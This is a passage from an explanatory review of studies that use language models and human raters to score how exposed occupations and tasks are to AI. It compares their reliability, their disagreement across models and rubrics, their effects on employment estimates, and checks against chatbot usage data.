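It is also unclear how much of the difference came from human input. The 2025 index used newer models as raters, and AI had improved. Gmyrek and colleagues attribute the higher scores for digital occupations largely to AI's new abilities, such as handling images and carrying out several steps in a row. To isolate the effect of the human ratings, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the examples based on those ratings.

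Small shifts in the scores would also change the counts. An occupation needs an average score of at least 0.6 to be in the highest category. Four of the 13 occupations in it, including general office clerks and web developers, average 0.60, while translators miss it with 0.59. If the raters shared an error of a few hundredths, correcting it would move several occupations into or out of the category.

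### What workers want and what AI specialists think is possible

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked separate questions about what workers want and what AI can do. Their database, WORKBank, covers 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. They surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025. The workers first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do it completely.

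The researchers also recruited 52 AI specialists, 25 of them doctoral students, to rate what AI could do at the time. At least two specialists rated each task. Their ratings put about three-quarters of the tasks in the high-capability half of the scale. These included the 32% of all tasks that also had low desire for automation.

Across tasks, workers' wishes and the specialists' capability ratings had a correlation of only 0.17. The two can differ without either group being wrong, because someone can believe that AI could do a task and still not want it to. Tax preparers gave the maximum score of 5 for wanting AI to schedule appointments with clients, while editors gave an average of 1.6 for wanting it to write articles and stories. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed or that made them worry about their jobs.

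Some of the weak correlation is also due to noise. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in wishes came from differences between tasks. The rest came from different workers answering differently about the same task. Averaging helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* workers when the reliability of a single rating is *r*:

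reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The study had at most about eight ratings per task, which gives a reliability of 8 × 0.05 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.30. Unreliable ratings make correlations look weaker than they are. A rough correction for noise in both the workers' and the specialists' ratings would raise the correlation from 0.17 to near 0.4, which is still modest.

Shao and colleagues found that the figure was about 40%, rather than 5%, in a subset of 238 tasks. But they chose those tasks partly because workers agreed about them, so a much higher figure was to be expected.

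Workers and specialists also rated how much human involvement each task needs, from level 1, where AI handles the task alone, to level 5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. The two groups' most common answers matched on 26.9% of tasks, compared with the 20% expected if both had picked among the five levels at random. Workers chose more human involvement than specialists on 47.5% of tasks and less on the remaining 26%.

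Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as the level of human involvement the workers want. But the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is at least partly a question of fact. A worker who answered 5 may have wanted to keep control, or may have expected AI to do the job badly. The specialists' ratings were not an especially reliable standard either. Even with additional reviews to keep the ratings close together, the specialists' agreement was 0.54 for capability and 0.51 for human involvement, on a chance-corrected scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

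Other researchers have started to use the workers' ratings. *JobBench* (2026) uses them to choose which tasks to test AI agents on, so that the tests cover work people want to delegate. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses them as a proxy for worker welfare and counts the tasks with an average wish for automation of at least 3.5. With so few ratings per task, a different sample of workers could move many tasks across that threshold. Averages over many tasks should be more reliable.

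### Models answering in place of people

If models could predict what workers and experts would answer, surveys would be much cheaper. The Inter-American Development Bank's AI-generated index of occupational exposure already relies on "synthetic surveys", in which a language model gives the kind of assessment that researchers would otherwise seek from experts. Whether this is a good substitute depends on how closely the model's answers match those of real people.

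*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a language model can reproduce workers' views of their own tasks. In the study, 202 workers said how meaningful, creative or pointless they found 171 tasks, and what traits they would want in an AI system that helped with them. A group of 197 software developers and other technical workers said which traits they would build in. GPT-4o then answered the same questions in the role of a worker or a developer.

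On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average, while workers differed from each other by 1.02. With developers, both gaps were about 1.3 points. GPT-4o therefore disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. But this standard is easy to meet when people disagree by a full point. A model that gave the typical answer for each task would be closer to individual workers than they are to each other, because its ratings wouldn't include personal quirks.

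Ranjit and colleagues also found that adding GPT-4o to the human raters increased the reliability of the workers' ratings from 0.63 to 0.74. To check whether this reflected real agreement, they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so they no longer matched the tasks. The shuffled ratings still produced nearly three-quarters of the increase (0.079 of 0.108). For developers, the increase was smaller, and the shuffled ratings produced about a third of it. GPT-4o did add some information about the tasks, but much less than one would infer from the full increase.

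The researchers then used GPT-4o to rate 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations, although their human ratings covered only 22 occupations. When they repeated the main analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven features that had distinguished exposed tasks from other tasks still did so. The exception, whether a task requires new ideas or creativity, is one of the study's more prominent findings. The test also covered feelings and preferences, so it provides little evidence that a model could reproduce the AI specialists' ratings of capability.

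Occupational prestige allows a cleaner test because it consists of what people think, so a good survey is the right standard. In *A Technological Construction of Society*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of 580 job titles and roles with those of 2,429 UK respondents. About half of the respondents rated prestige and the others rated value to society, both from 0 to 100. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as an average UK resident and repeated each question 50 times.

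GPT-4 got the overall ranking largely right, with correlations of 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. But its average ratings were too high, at 54 for prestige (46 in the survey) and 64 for social value (49 in the survey). Its repeated answers also varied far less than people's did, so they did not show how much the public disagrees.

Even after correcting for the difference in overall level, GPT-4's ratings differed from the public's by more than half a standard deviation on 110 occupations for prestige and 132 for social value, about a fifth of the list in each case. GPT-4 overrated several new digital jobs. For example, it gave chatbot conversation trainers 61 for social value, while people gave them 29. It also overrated charity collectors, and underrated some stigmatised or illegal occupations and some that are unusual in the UK, such as village healers. Matching scores can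 also be misleading. GPT-4 and the public both gave lifeguards about 70 for social value, but GPT-4 ranked them much lower than the public did because it gave most other jobs higher scores.

As with exposure, the correlation could be much weaker within a group of similar jobs. Among clerical jobs, which have the ILO's highest exposure scores, it was 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value.

GPT-4's ratings of occupational prestige were closest to those of white respondents over 25 and furthest from those of non-white men. Asking it to answer as a non-white man aged 55 or over hardly improved the match with that group. Newer models' training data probably includes more about chatbot trainers, but it will still include little about occupations that are new when the models are trained, which are often the ones AI has created or changed.

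### Whose rating should be the standard

The people concerned are the standard on questions of prestige or what workers want, and a model can only try to predict their answers. But whether AI can do a task well enough is a matter of fact, and workers, experts and models can all be wrong about it.

Workers know what a task involves, including parts that a one-line description leaves out, and they are the best judges of whether a result is good enough to use. But many know little about current AI, and Shao and colleagues warn that some may hold back honest answers because they worry about their jobs or about surveillance. Even experienced programmers, who know both the work and the tools, have misjudged how much AI speeds up their work.

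For the ILO study, Gmyrek and colleagues chose experts who understood labour markets, and did not require expertise in AI development, because they believed that technologists tend to overstate what technology can do in workplaces. For the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues chose technologists because workers might not know what AI can do. Both concerns are reasonable, but "expert rating" therefore means different things in the two studies. A doctoral student in AI may know where language models fail but not what a petroleum engineer's drilling records have to contain.

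Models are trained on more text about AI and work than any single worker or expert could read. This should help them most in rating tasks that people have described in detail in writing. It helps less when a task depends on unwritten knowledge, such as which customers need a phone call instead of an email. Models also have no experience of their own to correct what they learned from text.

A model can still be more consistent than the people researchers use to check it. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 responses from AI assistants for how well they supported users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 agreed more closely with the average human score (0.58) than individual workers did with the average of the others (0.32). The researchers read the cases where o3 and the crowd workers disagreed and tended to side with o3, suggesting that the workers might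 have lacked knowledge or time. They may well be right, but the human ratings are then no longer an independent check, as when Kim and colleagues settled the disputes between GPT-4o and their crowd workers.

Whether an index looks good can also depend on the comparison chosen. Scores from *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) correlate at 0.75 with the 2023 human ratings on 98 tasks, but at only 0.39 with scores for whole occupations based on human labels from the same study.

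Combining the judgments of workers and experts, as the ILO did, seems better than relying on one group, because the two are likely to make different mistakes. But when they disagree, there still has to be a way to decide who is right, and the ILO largely used models for this.

Models also influence human ratings by choosing what people rate. GPT-4o selected the computer-based occupations and tasks for WORKBank. Ranjit and colleagues found that a similar filter sometimes excluded occupations widely considered exposed to AI, such as nursing and teaching, so they exempted 427 occupations by hand. Surveying more workers would not have revealed this problem, because nobody would have asked them about the missing tasks.

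A better standard for capability is to have AI attempt the task and let people who know the work judge the result, which doesn't require them to have an opinion about AI in general. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) does something close to this. Workers rated model responses to 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. Most of these would take a person between one and ten hours. The workers also judged whether each example was realistic and representative, and the researchers discarded those that were not.

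This is stronger evidence than a rating of a task description, but it measures the quality of the output, not the time AI would save in a real job, where someone has to supply the context and check the work. GPT-4 also chose the tasks in this study, keeping those where it estimated that language models would reduce the time needed by at least 10%. Workers therefore never saw AI's output for any task that GPT-4 wrongly ruled out.

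## Giving different models the same rating task

If workers, experts and models can all be wrong about what AI can do, it is hard to tell whose exposure scores are right. It is much easier to measure how much the scores depend on the choice of model. Researchers give several models the same tasks and rubric, so any systematic difference between the scores comes from the models.

### One rubric and three newer models

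Yin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 label the same O*NET tasks using the 2023 rubric, and compared the results with GPT-4's original scores. Pairs of the newer models gave the same label to between 57% and 73% of tasks. The OpenAI and Google models agreed most, but still differed about 25% of the time, according to Business Today (2026). In 2023, GPT-4's own labels had changed about as often when its prompt changed slightly.

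Mean exposure was lowest of the three with Gemini, at 0.14, and highest with Claude, at 0.51. These are average scores, since the study's abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure and 0.51 is 3.6 times 0.14. The share of occupations at high risk is a separate result, which ranged from 3% to 51%, according to an interview with Yin published by Northwestern, her university. Two accounts of the study mix up these results, possibly because both ranges end at 51%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* describes the range of mean scores as the share of jobs at risk, and Yin, writing for IZA World of Labor, called it the share of occupations with "high direct exposure".

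In the same interview, Yin described the averages as the percentage of an average job's tasks that AI could affect. That would be exactly right if the averages count only E1 tasks, which a chatbot can speed up by itself. The phrase "direct exposure" suggests that they do.

Each task scores between 0 and 1, so Claude and Gemini, whose averages differ by 0.37, must have disagreed about at least about 37% of the tasks, depending on how tasks are weighted. No pair in the study disagreed about more than 43%. Claude and Gemini therefore disagreed about roughly two-fifths of the tasks, and Claude must have given the higher score in nearly all of those cases.

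Yes-or-no labels make it hard to tell whether two models disagree about which tasks are more exposed or only about how many to label as exposed. Suppose Claude puts 51% of tasks in E1 and Gemini puts 14% there, and every task on Gemini's list is also on Claude's. The models never contradict each other about which of two tasks is more exposed, yet their labels correlate at only 0.40 because many tasks are on Claude's list alone. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate", and the difference in how many tasks each model puts in E1 may explain much of that.

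The rest seems to come from differences in how the models understand certain kinds of work. The Financial Times reported that Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini gave them very low scores. The rubric tells raters to choose E0 for tasks that need a lot of human interaction. One rater might take "directing staff" to mean drawing up schedules and instructions, which a chatbot can do quickly, while another might take it to mean dealing with people. They could then put the task at opposite ends of the scale even if they agreed about what AI can do. Jobs that mix mental and physical work caused similar disagreements.

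Scores for specialised desk jobs also varied a lot. GPT-4 gave economists 10% in 2023, while GPT-5 gave them just over 50% and Claude 80%. All the models had the same definition of "exposure" but disagreed about how to apply it. Yin suggests that disagreement like this may reflect real uncertainty about what the word means, since people use it for anything from partial automation to the loss of a job. That explanation fits the public debate better than this experiment.

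### How the rater changes an employment estimate

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate AI's effect on employment. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in employment among more exposed workers or places with the change among less exposed ones over the same period. The coefficient is the extra change in employment associated with one more unit of exposure.

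For individual workers, the size of the coefficient varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. Some of this variation could come from models using the rating scale differently. If one model spreads its scores over twice as wide a range as another, the same change in employment is divided by twice as much exposure, so the coefficient halves even though the finding about the labour market is the same.

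Different units cannot explain why the county-level estimate changed sign. It was negative and significant with GPT-4's scores, and positive but insignificant with Gemini's. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect or a small loss of jobs, so Yin's statement in the IZA World of Labor article that higher exposure "predicted employment gains" under one model is a bit strong.

Yin and colleagues show that the errors in models' exposure scores are non-classical, meaning that they depend on other things, such as the kind of work. Suppose one model overrates the exposure of supervisory jobs, and employers happened to hire many supervisors for reasons unconnected with AI. A regression using that model's scores would attribute the hiring to AI exposure, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Economists often assume that measurement errors are random,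 or "classical", in which case they would pull an estimated effect towards zero without tending to reverse it.

Yin and co-authors recommend that anyone using AI-generated exposure scores report results from several models. Henseke and colleagues do this throughout their British study and also try to identify which parts of the rating process cause the models to disagree.

### Nine models and 1,100 combinations of task and occupation

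Henseke and colleagues took 44 general work tasks from the British Skills and Employment Surveys, such as writing long documents, selling, and handling other people's feelings. They paired each task with each of 25 occupation groups, since selling in a software company is different from selling in a building trade. This gave 1,100 combinations to rate. The raters were nine models from three developers, released between 2024 and 2026: five OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini models, and GLM 5.2.

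The surveys also asked workers how important each task was in their own jobs. The researchers used these answers to combine each model's ratings into an exposure score for each of 5,784 workers, with important tasks counting for more. This gave each worker nine scores, one for each model.

The models largely agreed on the ranking of the 1,100 combinations. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But some models gave higher scores overall than others. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 depending on the model, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

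The second range is so much wider because most jobs have similar scores, so a moderate difference in how generous the raters are can move many jobs above 0.5, where they count as "highly exposed". If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is about typical here, 2% of jobs score above 0.5 when the average is 0.29, and 34% do when the average is 0.46. Changing the definition of exposure has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from a quarter to a half, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, although the two sets of ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.90.

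The rest of the study therefore uses only percentile ranks. This avoids the problem of level because ranks leave out the level of exposure. Half of all workers are above the median whatever AI can do, so ranks cannot show how many people are highly exposed, or whether the whole workforce becomes more exposed as AI improves.

The models agree more on some parts of the ranking than on others. All nine ranked physical strength and stamina as the bottom two of the 44 tasks, and placed reading and writing long documents in the top half. The three lowest of the 78 occupations, all basic manual jobs, were in the bottom eight for every model. Rankings near the top varied more, with media professionals placed from 1st to 15th and information technology professionals from 1st to 12th. Some of these occupations have only a few dozen workers in the survey, which adds to the variation. Managers and professionals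 in the top skill group ranked slightly above the next group, which includes clerical workers, but two of the nine models reversed that order. Any of these models can be used to judge whether office work is more exposed than warehouse work, but it isn't safe to rely on just one when choosing between two kinds of office worker for a training programme.

### What moves the ratings

Henseke and colleagues varied one feature of the rating process at a time to find out where the differences come from. The table gives the reliability of a single rating and of the average of all the ratings compared. The measure is a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences in level, so it reflects only how similarly the ratings order the 1,100 combinations.

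| What varied | Ratings compared | Reliability of one | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 5 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Version of an OpenAI model | 5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Version of a Google model | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Vendor (the company that makes the model) | 3 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

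Changing the random seed, the starting point for the chance element in a model's answers, made the least difference. It amounts to asking the same question again. Researchers sometimes try to remove the chance element by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, but this had little effect for GPT-4o. Its zero-temperature ratings correlated with its ordinary ones at 0.91, and the ordinary ones already correlated with each other at 0.90. However, when Skills England, a government body, built a national classification of skills with the help of language models, repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, and the body had to revise its procedures.

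Changing the prompt's wording affected the ratings more. The alternative prompts had simpler phrasing, fewer worked examples or no reminder of the tools workers already have. The test covered only one model, so other models may be more or less sensitive to such changes.

Most surprisingly, the last rows show that three generations of Gemini agreed no better than three models from different companies, even though the Gemini models share a developer and probably much of their training data. A new version is often a new model, with newer training text and different methods of turning a text predictor into an assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a much lower average (0.29) than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.40).

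OpenAI's versions agreed noticeably better than different vendors' models did, so the finding does not hold for every company. With only three models in each of the last two rows, the difference between 0.75 and 0.76 is not meaningful. The practical lesson still seems right. A researcher who asks the latest model from each of three companies samples only one source of disagreement, and rescoring tasks with a new model can introduce bias even when the old model came from the same company.

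Newer versions did not consistently give higher scores either. The Financial Times reported that GPT-5's scores were about twice as high as GPT-4's, and that Yin suggested newer models have more information about recent advances in AI. But Gemini 2.5, also newer than GPT-4, gave the lowest scores in Yin's study. In the British study, average scores fell with each Gemini generation, while those of OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. If information about better AI raises scores, other differences between models are large enough to hide the effect.

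Henseke and colleagues attribute three-quarters of the variation in ratings to differences between the combinations of task and occupation, and a quarter to differences between the nine models doing the rating. Of that quarter, 28% comes from one vendor's models or one version scoring everything higher or lower, and the other 72% is disagreement over particular combinations. Using ranks removes the differences in overall scoring but not the disagreement over particular combinations, so the researchers also need to average over models.

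The largest change came from replacing the British rubric's probabilities with the single category used in the 2023 original. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings under the two rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.57, lower than that between any two models in the panel. Part of the drop is mechanical, because a score with three possible values produces many ties. Average exposure also rose to 0.54, above that of any of the nine models. Changing the rubric can therefore matter more than changing the model. The difference in rubrics may also explain some of the contrast between the two studies, because Yin and colleagues used the one-category version.

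### Pay and job adverts

The British study includes two labour-market analyses, and the choice of rater hardly affects one of them but decides the other.

Henseke and colleagues studied pay using survey data on 279,709 employees from 2017 to early 2026. They compared an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with one three-quarters of the way up. Between 2022 and the period after ChatGPT's release, pay in the more exposed occupation fell by 1.8% to 2.2% relative to the less exposed one, depending on which model's ratings were used. The fall was significant for all nine models. The pay gap had already narrowed between 2017 and 2022, so this is not evidence that AI caused the fall.

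For hiring, the researchers used official counts of new online job adverts. The same comparison showed about 13% fewer adverts for the more exposed occupation after 2022, and the direction was again the same with all nine models' ratings. But people can do many highly exposed jobs from home, and remote work grew sharply and then partly declined in the same years. The researchers therefore allowed adverts for jobs suited to remote work to follow their own path over time.

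With that control, the estimates no longer agreed across models. Seven models yielded significant increases of up to 18% in adverts for exposed jobs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o yielded slight falls. A researcher who used only one model could have published a precise estimate that was positive with GPT-5.5 or about zero with GPT-4o.

The control has this effect because it removes most of what the models agree on. Exposure and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so they share about two-thirds of their variance (0.82²). All nine models rate an analyst's job as more exposed than a cleaner's, but the analyst can also work from home and the cleaner can't, so this comparison contributes little once remote work is controlled for. The result then depends mainly on comparisons between jobs equally suited to remote work, where the models' rankings differ more.

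The pay analysis does not control for remote work, so the fair comparison is with the first advert result, which also held under all nine models. It is unclear whether the pay result would hold with the same control, so these findings don't show that pay is a more robust outcome than hiring.

### One estimate for each rater

Henseke and colleagues run every analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and publish all nine results. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis, because it follows each reasonable choice to its own conclusion. They also average the nine estimates and calculate a combined uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

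combined variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/9) × variance of the nine estimates

The first term is the usual uncertainty from a limited sample, and the second grows when the raters lead to different answers. In the pay analysis, a typical standard error is 0.007 (on a scale where 0.01 is about 1%), and the nine estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.0015. The combined standard error is still 0.007, and the raters account for about 5% of the variance. In the advert analysis with the remote-work control, the sampling error is about 0.009 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.065. The combined standard error is 0.069, and the raters account for 98% of the variance. The average estimate is an increase of about 10%, which is indistinguishable from zero with an error this large.

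A large raters' share doesn't mean that the conclusion is fragile. The share was already 92% in the first advert analysis, where all nine models gave the same sign, because the data contain more than a million combinations of occupation, area and quarter and the sampling error was small. The analysis probably also underestimates the sampling error, because it treats the same occupation in different areas as separate evidence, although exposure scores differ only between occupations. Correcting this would lower the raters' share, but the nine models' estimates would still range from slightly below zero to 18%.

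Henseke and colleagues describe their use of Rubin's formula as a heuristic. The nine models are not a random sample of all possible raters, and the combined figure leaves out any error they share. The range of the nine estimates represents the uncertainty better, and the formula is useful mainly because it accounts for disagreement that a plain average would hide. Rating 1,100 items with another model adds little work and costs far less than another survey.

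### An index on which the models agree more

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* reports much better agreement than Yin and colleagues found. Its index measures how feasible it would be to train AI to do a task by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward. It works best when a computer can simulate the setting and check the result.

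A rater first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the score is zero. Otherwise the rater answers eight questions on a scale from 1 to 10, such as how objectively one can verify success, how cheaply one can simulate the work, and whether the task produces something that others can inspect. The task's score is the average of the eight answers, rescaled to 0 to 100, so an average of 5.5 becomes 50. Data entry clerks and proofreaders have the highest scores, while dishwashers and stonemasons score zero.

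Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 each rated the tasks. Their scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and Gemini's scores for whole occupations correlated at 0.97 with each of the other two. Their average occupation scores were also close, at 29.0 for Gemini, 29.3 for GPT and 33.1 for GLM. By contrast, the highest average in Yin's study was 3.6 times the lowest.

The choice of statistic explains part of this. Yin and colleagues counted identical labels, and that count falls when one rater is slightly more generous, whereas a correlation need not. But the close averages don't depend on correlation, so the choice of statistic cannot explain all of it.

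The physical tasks also raise the correlation between models. About 44% of tasks score zero because they need a body, and pairs of models agreed on that first decision for about 94% to 95% of tasks. Suppose two models agree on it for 95% of tasks and give the non-physical tasks scores that average around 52, with a standard deviation of 15, but are otherwise unrelated. Their task scores would still correlate at about 0.75. To reach 0.88, their scores for the non-physical tasks would have to correlate at about 0.8, so the models probably agree about desk work too. In the British study, only four of the 44 tasks are manual, so its median correlation of 0.81 depends less on this easy distinction.

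Newer models are a weaker explanation. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Luna, and GLM-5.3 is a close successor of GLM 5.2. The recent models in the British panel also differed from each other, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 0.29 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.35. Which companies' models were included may matter more, since Claude gave the highest scores in Yin's study and neither of the other two studies included a Claude model.

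The question itself seems the most likely cause. Rating exposure requires opinions about current AI, existing software and professional norms, whereas a task's description often makes clear whether the task produces something one can inspect. Averaging eight answers also cancels some of the noise in each. These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in many ways. Someone could test the question's effect directly, at little expense, by giving the same three models the 2023 rubric and seeing whether their averages spread apart again.

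Changing a question so that models answer it consistently can also change what it measures. Among non-physical tasks, the reinforcement-learning scores for occupations have a correlation of −0.10 with the 2023 exposure scores from human annotators. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists rank high on exposure and low on the reinforcement-learning index, while power plant operators and railway conductors do the reverse. An AI system might save a chief executive a lot of time even if nobody can build a training exercise for the job. A government that wants to know whose work AI will change has to choose between these two rankings, and the close agreement of three models on one of them doesn't help it choose.

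## Checking model ratings against observed AI use

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong, so several research teams have compared exposure scores with how people use AI, based on surveys of workers and the logs of chatbots such as Claude. Use is an imperfect test because people may not use AI for tasks it could speed up, or may try it on tasks where it saves them no time. But if the scores measure exposure at all, workers in highly exposed jobs should use AI more than others.

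### Workers' reports of using AI

The British survey behind the index by Henseke and colleagues asked workers in 2023 and 2024 whether they used AI software. The index predicts their answers with an AUC of 0.72, which means that a randomly chosen user has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen non-user 72% of the time. Use also grew mainly in exposed jobs. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the estimated share of users rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of workers but did not rise in the least exposed fifth.

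A model could achieve some of this success just by telling office work from manual work. Henseke and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same broad occupational group. A worker at the 75th percentile of exposure was still 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI than a worker at the 25th percentile.

The survey also asked about three other technologies. The same comparison gave a gap of 24 points for information-sharing technology, 18 points for software that simplifies mental tasks, and no clear gap for automated machinery. The machinery result is reassuring, because an index of exposure to language models should not predict who works with machinery. But the index predicts the use of information-sharing technology about as well as it predicts AI use, which suggests that it partly measures how digital a job is. Among workers who used the other three technologies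 to the same extent, the gap for AI was 15 points.

Henseke and colleagues then added nine existing exposure indices to the comparison. Five indices from before generative AI barely changed the original gap of 22.6 points. Three indices of exposure to generative AI based on human judgments reduced it to 16.0, and GPT-4's 2023 scores reduced it slightly further, to 15.4, leaving about two-thirds of the association.

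Some of the remaining 15.4 points may come from the British index's extra detail about workers, so this result doesn't show that the nine newer models rate tasks better than earlier raters did. The rival indices give everyone in an occupation the same score, while the British index also takes into account which tasks each worker considers important. A secretary who says writing long documents is essential gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and is probably more likely to use AI.

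Another check was whether the index resembles other models' ratings more than human ones. The index has a correlation of 0.758 with the 2023 scores from human annotators and 0.753 with those from GPT-4. If language models shared a bias that people lack, the index should match GPT-4's scores more closely.

### Claude conversations and the test for drift

Unlike surveys, chatbot logs don't depend on what workers recognise as AI. Anthropic has published 630 groups of similar Claude conversations, with the share of traffic in each. Henseke and colleagues had a Gemini model match these groups to the 44 tasks in the British survey and found that the more exposed tasks had more traffic. On average, moving halfway up the exposure ranking went with moving about a quarter of the way up the traffic ranking, and the relationship was statistically significant with every rater.

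The result was slightly stronger when a DeepSeek model did the matching. It was weaker, though still significant, with a simpler method that compares sentence meanings without generating text. This test covers only 44 tasks. Each task has the same traffic share in every occupation, so the test provides no evidence about which jobs use Claude.

Another worry is that newer models simply repeat what they have read about how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues tested this by pairing earlier and later models from the same company. They looked for tasks that the later model rated higher than expected from the earlier model's rating, and checked whether these were the tasks people used AI for. As a comparison, they ran the test in reverse, since an earlier model cannot have learned from text written after its training.

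When use was measured by workers' reports, none of the six model pairs showed significant drift towards heavily used tasks. When it was measured by Claude traffic, one pair did, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings closer to actual use than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The newer model may have learned what people use AI for, or it may just be better at assessing the tasks. The other five results are only weak evidence against drift, because successive models' ratings are so similar that there is little change to explain.

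### Why a shared error could survive all these tests

Comparing a model's ratings with another measure can reveal an error only if the other measure doesn't share it. Human annotators, workers and language models all draw on the same public discussion of AI, so their agreement may partly reflect shared beliefs. Chatbot traffic records what people do, but beliefs influence that too. If lawyers keep hearing that AI is good at legal research, they will try it, and the traffic will seem to confirm a high rating even if AI doesn't halve the time the research takes.

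Pay and job adverts depend less on people's opinions of AI, but the British analyses could not separate the effects of AI from those of earlier trends and remote work. Henseke and colleagues therefore conclude that their index has predictive value, but that the size of any error shared by all nine models is unknown.

These tests also all use rankings, so they could not detect an error of level.

### How Anthropic and Microsoft measure use

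*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) uses Claude's logs to score each O*NET task. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and was rated feasible (E1, E2 or E3) in the 2023 scores. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, and uses in which Claude does the work itself count for more than uses in which it assists a person. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long workers spend on each task.

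By this measure, Claude covers 33% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while 94% of that work is feasible according to the 2023 scores. Some of the gap comes from slow adoption. For example, authorising drug refills is fully exposed according to the 2023 scores, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed it up, but had not observed anyone using Claude for it.

*Working with AI*, a Microsoft study, builds a similar measure from Copilot conversations, using GPT-4o to identify the work activities involved. Both companies' measures therefore rely partly on model judgment, because a model assigns each conversation to a task. In Anthropic's measure, the 2023 exposure scores also determine which tasks can count.

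That second condition makes Anthropic's measure circular as a test of the 2023 scores. If GPT-4 wrongly rated a task E0, the task would count as unused even if people used Claude for it every day. The condition excludes little traffic, since only 3% of Claude use falls on E0 tasks, but it means the measure can't reveal any task that the 2023 scores wrongly rated E0.

Mouchel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), show how much this flatters the 2023 scores. They used 3,391 test tasks, of which 257 counted as used on Claude. GPT-4's labels ranked used tasks above unused ones with an AUC of 0.766, which looks respectable. But 1,528 of the 3,134 unused tasks were rated E0, so every used task was certain to rank above them. Tossing a coin to rank the other 1,606 would give an AUC of

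(1,528 + 0.5 × 1,606) ÷ 3,134 = 0.744

Among the tasks that GPT-4 called feasible, its AUC was 0.543, barely better than the coin.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that E1 tasks account for 68% of Claude use, although they are only about 14% of all tasks. The reason is probably that a few very popular tasks, many of them in programming, account for most of the traffic, while the AUC counts every task once. The MIT data imply that about 19% of E1 tasks count as used, compared with 15% of E2 and E3 tasks. GPT-4's labels therefore identify the kind of work that dominates Claude's traffic, but they are little help in predicting which of two feasible tasks people will bring to Claude.

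### An index from seven open models

Mouchel and colleagues built their own index to find out which design choices affect the result. Seven freely downloadable models from six developers rated every O*NET task, once with added context and once without.

As context, each model received up to five relevant passages from about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts. It also received survey data on the occupation, such as how often workers talk face to face and how much responsibility they have for other people's safety. The third part of the context was an instruction to divide the task into two to five steps and base the label on whichever step takes up most of the time. This instruction keeps a task from counting as exposed just because AI could write up the notes afterwards.

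The researchers then combined the seven ratings into a plain average and a weighted average. They chose the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to Anthropic's measure of Claude use. The table compares the four resulting versions with GPT-4's 2023 scores. The last column gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Scores | AUC, all tasks | AUC, feasible tasks | Average task score | Workers above 0.5 (millions) |
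|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.348 | 36.2 |
| Seven models, no context | 0.813 | 0.653 | 0.465 | 69.0 |
| No context, fitted to Claude use | 0.821 | 0.670 | 0.377 | 49.9 |
| With context | 0.797 | 0.642 | 0.311 | 39.0 |
| With context, fitted to Claude use | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.257 | 30.1 |

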